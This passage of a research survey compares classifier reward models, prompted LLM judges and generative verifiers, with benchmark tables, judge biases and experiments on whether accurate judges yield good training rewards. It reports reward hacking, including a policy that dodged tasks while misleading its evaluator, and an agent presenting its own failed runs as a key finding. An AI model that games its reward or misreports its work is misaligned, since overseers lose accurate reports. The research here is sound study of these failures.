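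Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, found the same decline with a different judge, which first lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into those that matter and those that don't. After imitation training, it chose the better answer in 74.5% of pairs from a set based on HelpSteer3. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised accuracy only to 75.1%, while the share of correct verdicts without evidence matching the reference rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. With an added reward for finding the right differences, accuracy reached 77.7% and that share fell to 4.6%. A language model wrote the reference evidence here, and a judge can have a good reason that the reference lacks, so some of the unmatched verdicts may have been sound.

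Their benchmark scores link the decline to weaker generalization. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which deliberately uses style as a distraction. A version also rewarded for its evidence improved on both, to 86.1% and 76.1%. A judge that writes reasons can therefore still learn the shortcuts that researchers usually associate with classifiers, and its reasons may then do little to help it judge unfamiliar answers accurately.

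## What prompted judges show without any training to judge

Classifiers and direct verifiers both learn from a contrast between good and bad answers, so studying them can't show whether a model needs that contrast to judge well. Prompted judges seem to provide a comparison without that training, because they give usable verdicts as soon as someone describes the task. If they handle unfamiliar answers as well as trained classifiers do, discriminative training is unlikely to be the reason reward models generalize.

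### What a chat model has already learned about judging

Most chat models have already been trained, as policies, on comparisons between answers, so the argument's assumption that a prompted judge has had no discriminative training is only partly true. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, whose training data is public, learned by DPO from about 270,000 preference pairs labeled with GPT-4o's choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also used this data to train classifiers.

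Tulu was trained on these pairs as a policy, so it learned which answers to write, not which verdicts to give. Malik and colleagues provide a partial test of whether such training also improves judging. They built classifiers from Tulu at three stages and trained them all on the same preferences. The classifiers averaged 68.2% when they started from the supervised fine-tuned model and 68.7% when they started from either the DPO model or the final model. The policy's own preference training seems to have added almost nothing. But the classifiers' training data included the pairs Tulu had learned from, which could hide a benefit that a prompted judge would still have.

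Some general models also practise judging. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) mentions that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, uses self-critique for subjective judgments. Pretraining text presumably also contains marked homework, reviews and corrections. Developers of closed models publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't check how much judging it includes.

A prompted judge's success can therefore show that a model doesn't need a scoring layer or labelled answers for the task it is judging, but not that it could judge well without ever having learned from good and bad answers side by side. Testing that would require prompting a model that has had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then prompting the same model after preference training to compare its judgments.

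Generalization is also harder to test in prompted judges than in classifiers. Researchers know a classifier's training set, so they know which answers are unfamiliar to it, but they don't know what most prompted judges were trained on. RewardBench 2 reduces this problem by drawing about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots.

### Two answer formats and three biases

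Zheng and colleagues established the use of prompted judges in 2023 with pairwise comparison and single-answer grading. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairwise comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Because of this result, many researchers replaced human raters with prompted judges, although a judge that agrees with people also repeats some of their mistakes.

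The same study looked for three biases. When the judges compared two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude v1 only 24%. To test for length bias, the researchers padded answers with reworded copies of their own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. GPT-4 and Claude v1 also gave their own answers higher win rates than people did, by roughly 10 and 25 points respectively, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference. All these judges are now obsolete, so the figures don't describe current models.

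Tim's cable problem can illustrate the check for position bias. Suppose a judge favours the correct solution by $d$ on the scale of logits, and favours whichever solution comes first by $b$. The probability that it names the first solution is

$$\sigma(b+d)\ \text{ if the correct one is first,}\qquad \sigma(b-d)\ \text{ if the wrong one is first}$$

With $d=0.5$ and $b=0.9$, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60. The judge picks whichever solution comes first, so its two verdicts conflict and Zheng and colleagues' rule records a tie. Averaging the probabilities loses less information. The correct solution's chance of winning is 0.80 in one order and 0.40 in the other, so it wins with an average of 0.60. In general, the two verdicts agree only if the difference in quality is larger than the position bias ($|d|>|b|$).

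Swapping the order does not expose the other two biases, because they don't depend on the answer's position. Suppose the wrong solution is longer and the judge's length bias favors it by 0.8, so that $d$ becomes $0.5-0.8=-0.3$. A judge with no position bias would then choose the wrong solution in both orders and pass the check.

Single-answer grading avoids position bias but produces many ties. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked the same judges either to pick the best of several long answers or to mark each one separately. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% when picking and 53.1% when marking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The researchers counted a case as wrong whenever a worse answer tied with the best one. Averaging all possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, as Wang, Zhang and Choi did, would break many of these ties, so much of the drop may come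 from how the researchers read the marks, not from worse judgment.

### Standings by type of task

*RewardBench* (2024) reported that the best classifiers beat the best prompted judges on its benchmark. The benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2, is harder. In most parts, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the judge scores every right answer above every wrong one. The table shows percentage scores for two classifiers and two prompted judges.

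| Type of task | Skywork-Reward-V2 (classifier, Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork-Reward (older classifier, Llama 3.1 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 69.9 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 42.5 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.2 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
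| Ties | 81.2 | 74.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The classifier leads on average, but Gemini is 12 points ahead in mathematics, where it helps to work out the answer before judging. The classifier's largest lead over Gemini is on "focus", where the bad answers address a slightly different question. For example, a bad answer to a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 describes the bomb's effect on later international relations. In safety, the right verdict depends on a policy about which requests to refuse. Labelled preferences can teach such a policy, while a short general prompt may not specify it. Safety filters may also have blocked some of the commercial models' judgments, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how well they judge.

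Malik and colleagues prompted each judge both to rank the answers and to rate them one at a time, then reported the better result. This choice favored prompted judges in the comparison.

The published gap between prompted judges and trained reward models is wider on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 72.5% on RM-Bench and 59.8% on JudgeBench, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 75.2% and 56.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2 built from Qwen3-8B reached 82.6% and 73.4%. These prompted judges date from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

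*JudgeBench* (2024) also scores the two kinds of judge differently. It shows pairwise judges each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, whereas a classifier scores each answer by itself and can't contradict itself in this way. A pairwise judge that guessed at random would get about 25% rather than 50%, so the 44.6% scored by a service based on Gemini 1.5 Pro is not below chance.

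The top models score about the same on long answers. On Long-form RewardBench, a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with only 3 billion parameters scored 74.9%, GPT-4.1 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 74.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers do better overall and generative models do better at reasoning. The claim about reasoning rests mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 90.2% of the reasoning pairs right. The small Skywork classifier got 78.7% of them right, slightly more than GPT-4.1.

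The labels for the other four types of task came from prompted judges, which complicates the results. GPT-4o scored the answers against written criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its choices. Yet when GPT-4o simply had to pick the best answer, it agreed with those labels only 47 to 60% of the time. The same model can evidently reach quite different verdicts under different instructions, so a benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

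Huang and colleagues also tested one generative judge and one classifier on answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in which they had planted false statements or harmful phrases. GPT-4o found fewer errors as the answers grew longer and did worst when errors were in the middle. A Skywork classifier was hardly affected by length but found errors more easily near the end. In another experiment, they trained classifiers and generative judges on preference pairs of different lengths. The classifiers performed about equally well whatever the length, while the generative judges needed long training examples to do well on long answers. For changes in length, this contradicts the claim that generative judges generalize better.

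### Comparisons that hold something fixed

The classifiers and prompted judges in the table above differ in base model, data and training, so differences in their scores can have several causes. The two Skywork classifiers both use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model but were trained on different preference data, and the newer one averages 11 points more. Malik and colleagues found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama base with a 70-billion-parameter one, trained on the same data, added only 3.3 points.

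Results on RM-Bench show where the newer data helps. In the benchmark's easy version, the better answer has the more appealing style, while in the hard version the worse answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores in the next table, which are percentages.

| Classifier | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B (older data) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
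| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with 40 million training pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The older classifier did worse than chance on the hard version, so it often chose the response with the more attractive style. A model 45 times smaller beat it after training on the newer data. The older data also seems to have limited the gain from a larger base model. *Patterning in Practice* reports an average of 66.9% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma classifier trained on that data and 67.6% for the 27-billion-parameter one. A Bradley–Terry loss evidently doesn't protect a classifier from learning shortcuts if the training data rewards them.

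The newer Skywork data is larger and more carefully selected, so these scores can't separate the effects of quantity and quality. Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that quality matters a great deal. They trained classifiers from five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on either the 270,000 Tulu pairs or an older Skywork collection of 80,000. The smaller collection gave a higher average for every base model, by 1 to 4 points. With the supervised fine-tuned Tulu model as the base, training on the Skywork data gave a score 22 points higher on focus but 11 points lower on factuality. Training on both collections together worked best for all five base models.

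The base model matters too, even at a fixed size. On RM-Bench, a classifier built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 points higher on average than one built from Qwen3 8B, although Qwen3 is the newer model. The advantage of a good base is easier to explain on mathematics, where classifiers built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, outperformed Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu classifiers. General post-training also helped. With identical preference data, a classifier built from the instruction-tuned Llama 8B averaged 72.8%, compared with 64.9% for one built from the pretrained model. For Qwen, the figures were 73.3% and 68.2%. Some of what makes a good classifier is therefore in place before anyone trains it to discriminate.

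The most useful comparison for prompted judges is between a model before and after training to judge. *S2J* (2025) lists RewardBench scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without training to judge and for four generative judges that different teams trained from 7B Qwen2.5 models.

| Part of RewardBench | Untrained (%) | Four trained judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5 | 92.2–97.8 |
| Hard chat | 58.3 | 65.8–76.5 |
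| Safety | 80.4 | 84.6–88.0 |
| Reasoning | 80.0 | 86.7–96.1 |
| Average | 79.1 | 84.9–88.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the untrained judge already had about three quarters of the best trained judge's advantage over chance. Training helped a lot on hard chat, where the worse answer is often the more appealing one, but didn't help on easy chat. The gains may be partly specific to this benchmark, which developers have targeted since 2024. On RMB, the two trained judges with a listed average beat the untrained model by only 3 and 5 points. Mahan and colleagues' DPO-trained judge had a similar gain on unfamiliar data. On PPE Correctness, the plain classifier of Lee, Bai and colleagues did slightly worse than its untrained base model.

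Training a model to judge can also narrow what it can do. Huang and colleagues asked three judges, trained mostly on pairs of answers, to choose among four. One, with 32 billion parameters, gave no valid verdict in 23% of cases, and another gave none in 69%. General chat models rarely have this problem because they have learned to follow many kinds of instructions.

Better instructions can partly substitute for training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues give a judge a written procedure and a library of rubrics, reference answers and code-checking tools to open as needed. They report that this judge beat ordinary prompted judges, and that the gain came from the procedure and not just from more context or tools. Knowledge about how to judge can evidently come from outside the model's weights, without training that contrasts good and bad answers.

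These results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, that a model must learn from labelled comparisons before it can judge unfamiliar answers. They better fit a weaker version, in which a capable chat model already judges fairly well, and labelled comparisons teach it standards that a prompt doesn't specify and correct its bias toward style. But the classifiers with the best data also had far more of it, and none of these studies trained a model on the same judgments without a contrastive loss. The gains therefore show that labelled preferences help, but not that a particular loss is responsible.

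### Frontier models judging new work

The newest prompted judges in the RewardBench 2 and long-form comparisons above are models from 2025. Evidence about later models comes from judging real work, which is harder. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety built a judge from a frontier model to decide whether clients would accept freelance projects completed by AI agents. The judge opened the files in real applications and compared each project with a professional's version. The researchers set the judge's acceptance threshold to match human evaluators on work by four earlier models, then used the judge to evaluate work by two newer ones.

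Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a benchmark that measures only rankings would not have revealed the error. Anyone who uses a judge to decide whether work is good enough would notice it. The error is also a failure to generalize, because a threshold that was right for older models was wrong for the newer ones.

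The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's limited skill with professional software. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that in mathematics, a strong solver's mistakes were hard to detect for a judge that couldn't solve the problem itself.

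Models also have trouble judging their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tend to overrate their own output, so it had a separate critic agent review each project, which improved the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an example of poor self-assessment from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

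A model may overrate its own output because it favours its own work, or because the lack of skill that caused the flaws also keeps it from detecting them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the model judge equally flawed work by another model. If lack of skill were the only cause, the overrating should fade as models improve. But Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more so.

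Training on preferences doesn't remove this self-preference. Malik and colleagues used classifiers built from different base models to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Classifiers built from a given base model ranked answers from that model, or from its family, higher than the other classifiers did. The pattern remained when the researchers compared only classifiers trained on the same preference data. The effect was slight, but replacing a prompted judge with a classifier built from the same model may still leave some of the bias.

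## Whether more accurate judges give better rewards in training

Researchers proposed the hypothesis about discriminative training to explain why policies improve when a reward model scores their answers. Accuracy on a fixed test set tests this hypothesis only indirectly, because a judge can rank thousands of fixed pairs correctly and still give poor rewards in training. The policy changes with every update and soon writes answers unlike those the judge learned from. Training also pushes the policy toward answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. If the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, the policy is *reward hacking*.

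### Reasoning judges that rank better but train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested reasoning judges and answer-only judges both on fixed pairs and in training. The task was creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story immediately. This reference evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges to write "A" or "B" using supervised fine-tuning, and the reasoning judges using GRPO.

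Raychev and colleagues trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs whose verdicts cancelled out and used the rest for DPO. Every ten steps, they saved some of the policy's stories. The reference evaluator later compared stories from different stages of training and different runs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

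On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. But in training, the answer-only judges usually produced the better policy. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was, with each policy measured at its peak.

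| Policy (billions of parameters) | Judge (billions of parameters) | Lead with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge was ahead in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each judge trained one policy per setting, so a second run could give different gaps.

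The highest rating, 1736, went to the largest policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peaks, an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating by its own reasoning judge rose by 163 points while its rating by the reference evaluator fell by 301. With reasoning judges of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, perhaps because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner.

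Judges larger than the policy were also useful. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1488 to 1719. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1507 to 1451. Swamy and colleagues had found no benefit from reward models larger than the policy, but they used best-of-N to choose among short summaries. Stories may be harder to judge, and training optimizes against the judge more strongly than best-of-N does. Either way, the result is evidence against a general claim that judging is simple enough for a small model. Raychev and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that judging is harder than writing.

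Both kinds of judge in this experiment are generative, so the result isn't direct evidence about classifiers. The answer-only judge is closer to a classifier because it is a direct verifier. Its success is consistent with the view that learning to discriminate makes rewards robust, but it is equally consistent with Razin and colleagues' account of direct verifiers. The result mainly counts against the assumption that the gains reasoning brings on static tests carry over to training.

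### Why accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

Raychev and colleagues give a short calculation that shows how a judge's mistakes affect DPO. For a pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be the log ratio of the better story minus that of the worse one. With the right label the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and with the wrong label it is $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients of the two losses differ by

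$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

When a judge prefers the worse of two stories, the gradient pushes the policy toward that story, in a direction that depends on how the two differ. Accuracy measures how often this happens, but not whether the pushes are in the same direction. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 pairs out of 100. One judge's mistakes are random, so the pushes partly cancel. The other judge is wrong whenever the worse story has a more dramatic opening line, so the pushes add up. The policy then writes more dramatic openings, which give the judge more chances to make the same mistake. Raychev and colleagues did not measure these gradients, so this example shows only what could happen.

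The most accurate version of a judge need not be the most useful. In one study, researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. *R-Align* (2026) describes a starker case, in which two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Each was used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general tasks, science, code and following instructions.

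### The choice of reference evaluator

Raychev and colleagues' comparison has two main weaknesses. First, the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the difference. Second, the reference evaluator was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning. It may have failed to detect the same flaws as the answer-only judges, in which case policies that exploited those judges would also have received high scores from the evaluator. One warning sign is that when policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories that the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

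As a check, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the peaks of two settings. Policies trained with the answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%), which is too close to show which judge is better. But their Elo leads in those settings, 135 and 269 points, imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, so at least the size of the lead seems to depend on the evaluator.

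Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different reference evaluator in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. They trained Qwen3 judges on its marks from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train policies by GRPO. All the policies trained with answer-only judges ended up reward hacking, and larger judges only delayed it. With some of the reasoning judges, the policies' marks from the reference evaluator kept rising. The table compares these outcomes with each judge's static agreement with the evaluator (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100).

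| Judge | Static agreement | Marks from the reference evaluator late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with written criteria from the evaluator | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation of the evaluator's reasoning first | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation of the evaluator's reasoning first | 89.3 | Rose |

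Static agreement doesn't predict the outcome, since the judge with the highest agreement failed while one almost four points lower succeeded. Even success didn't mean the answers were good. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a highly rated policy and found that it avoided the tasks and misled the evaluator about the quality of its answers. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, and gave an 8-billion-parameter policy a creative-writing score of about 90%.

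The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' study. In each study, the successful judges were the ones that reached verdicts the same way as the reference evaluator. Such a judge may train policies that the evaluator rates highly because the judge shares the evaluator's weaknesses. Neither study had people rate the policies' answers, so they don't show whether reasoning judges or answer-only judges train better policies.

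### Direct verdicts in mathematics and other subjects

Researchers can measure a policy's progress more objectively when questions have known answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics with verifiers that compare its final answer with the correct one. A program checked each answer first, and the verifier reviewed only the answers the program rejected, some of which were correct but written in a different form.

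Fine-tuning a reasoning verifier with 1.5 billion parameters improved its static results but made it a worse source of rewards. The share of correct answers in this group that it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But the policy's best average over six benchmarks fell from 57.3% with the original verifier to 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, barely above the 55.0% with the program alone. After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the policy began earning rewards for answers that were just a single symbol or a long string of gibberish.

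xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict at once, held up much better. Throughout training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o, which served as the standard. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues added misleading openings to wrong answers. These fooled the fine-tuned reasoning verifier 35% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify 0.2% of the time. A version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters was just as robust, so size isn't the explanation.

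Huang and colleagues call xVerify "discriminative", though its format is that of a direct verifier, and suggest that learning to separate correct from incorrect answers taught it to ignore irrelevant text. They also offer a second explanation, that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because xVerify and the reasoning verifier differed in training data as well as format. It supports the first only in the broad sense that a model trained to give labels supplied reliable rewards.

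*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a direct verifier with 7 billion parameters across many subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. The verifier reads the last step of a solution and a reference answer, then writes whether they match. A 72-billion-parameter model supplied the 160,000 training labels. The solutions came from a policy during its reinforcement learning, so the verifier learned from answers that changed as the policy improved.

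The table shows the percentage of test questions that policies answered correctly after training on increasing numbers of questions, with rewards from either fixed matching rules or the verifier.

| Training questions | Mathematics: rules | Mathematics: verifier | Many subjects: rules | Many subjects: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
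| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The verifier's rewards remained useful as training went on, while the rule-based rewards eventually did harm. The verifier also beat the rules by about ten points on NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, neither of which was used to train it. A generative verifier can evidently supply rewards in new subjects without writing out reasoning. But having a reference answer makes its task much easier, and Su and colleagues didn't train a classifier for comparison. The 72-billion-parameter model that labelled the verifier's training data also graded the final results, although it agreed closely with GPT-4o.

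### Why verdict probabilities make poor rewards after reasoning

A judge can rank answers well and still give rewards that carry little information. *RRC* found that a generative reward model ranked answers better than a classifier, but that this advantage nearly disappeared in reinforcement learning. One cause is that verdict probabilities move close to 0 or 1 after written reasoning. For a generative model that reasoned about one answer at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the verdict follows from the reasoning and indicates little about how good the answer is.

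This is a particular problem for GRPO because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. Suppose four of eight answers get a reward of 0.99 and the other four get 0.98. GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0, even though the difference of 0.01 may be pure noise.

The remedy in *RRC* is to use only the judge's comparisons and ignore its probabilities. The judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins:

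$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i\succ y_j\,]$$

Here $y_i\succ y_j$ means that the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Eight answers require 28 comparisons, one for each pair. If the verdicts form a cycle, a further step looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of them as possible. In a second version, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of answers that a reference policy wrote in advance, and the reward is the number of these that the new answer beats. The standard of comparison therefore doesn't change as the policy improves.

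The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers. All the reward models have 3 billion parameters and learned from the same preferences. The first two columns are scores on open-ended tasks, and the third is the percentage of math problems solved.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
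| Generative, verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Generative, verdict probability without reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 43.0 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| Generative, wins over fixed answers | 35.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, counting wins increased the generative model's lead over the classifier from 0.9 points to 5.9. The extra computation doesn't explain this, because averaging the judge's verdict probabilities over the same number of runs gave a score of only 30.1.

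When the ranking within a group is consistent, neighbouring answers always differ by one win, whether they are nearly equal or far apart in quality. Win counts therefore don't reflect how large the differences in quality are, contrary to what *RRC* claims. The benefit more likely comes from separating answers that were tied under the collapsed probabilities. A classifier's scores can also be converted into ranks by sorting them, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained on such ranks. The generative models were also trained on human explanations, while the classifier was not. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5.9-point lead requires a generative judge.

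These results weaken the second view's claim that generative verifiers are better reward models, since better ranking alone helped little in training. They support the third view in a general sense, because changing only how the reward was read from the judge made a large difference. The mechanism that Razin and colleagues proposed does not explain that difference, because it concerns scores computed from the probabilities of an answer's own tokens, and none of the rewards in the table are computed that way.

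### Critics that reason before they predict

The strongest evidence for generative models in training comes from a related task. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, replaced the classifier that usually serves as a *critic* with a model that reasons first. A reward model scores a finished answer. A critic reads an unfinished one and predicts the average reward the current policy would get by completing it:

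$$V(x,y_{\le k})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\mid x,\,y_{\le k}\big]$$

In Tim's cable problem, this value might be 0.7 before the policy writes the price of the bundle and 0.1 after it incorrectly writes 8 dollars. The correct value depends on the policy, because a stronger one might notice the error and fix it. So a critic's target changes during training, unlike a reward model's.

The critic helps assign credit or blame for the final reward to individual tokens. In Shan and colleagues' version, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value just before that token. If the solution is wrong and earns 0, the mistaken price gets an advantage of −0.7, and the steps after it get only −0.1 because the value had already fallen to 0.1. GRPO would give every token in the solution the same advantage.

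A policy also has little to gain from fooling a critic. The value before a token is the same whichever token comes next, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{k+1}\sim\pi}\big[V(x,y_{\le k})\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{k+1}\mid x,y_{\le k})\big]=V(x,y_{\le k})\,\nabla\!\sum_{y_{k+1}}\pi(y_{k+1}\mid x,y_{\le k})=0$$

A poor critic therefore makes training noisier but doesn't, on average, change its goal. The risk that undermined the reasoning judges in the earlier experiments is mostly absent.

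Predicting values should be hard for a classifier. Swamy and colleagues argue that the kind of value a critic has to learn is what makes a policy's task harder than a classifier's. Shan and colleagues add an argument from complexity theory. Some values take a long chain of dependent steps to compute, and a transformer that predicts in a single pass has only a fixed number of layers to carry them out. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds ($\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{P}$), such a model can't represent these values at any practical size, but one that writes out intermediate steps can.

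Both kinds of critic, classifiers and generative critics, were trained from Qwen3 models to predict the success of one fixed policy on mathematics problems. The classifiers' errors hardly fell as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while the generative critics improved steadily. The next table shows mean squared errors on problems progressively less like the training data.

| Test problems | Shift from the training data | Classifier critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
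|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Errors can't be compared across rows, because values are easier to predict when a policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Within each row, the generative critic had a lower error, and its relative advantage was at least twice as large on the two datasets furthest from the training data as on familiar problems. This counts against any claim that classifiers generalize better as a rule.

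The effect on the policy was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with the generative critic. Over three runs, it averaged 50.9% with a classifier critic and 50.0% with GRPO, which uses no critic. The generative critic had only one run, and each step took about 2.1 times as much computation as with a classifier critic.

Being good at judging doesn't make a model a good critic. When prompted to predict values, GPT-5 had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained generative critic with 8 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-5's lack of knowledge about the policy, and telling it the policy's size and average success rate did reduce its error from 0.164 to 0.129. The generative critic also received this information, while the classifier critic did not. This difference explains only a small part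 of the generative critic's advantage over the classifier, because its error without the information was still only 0.058.

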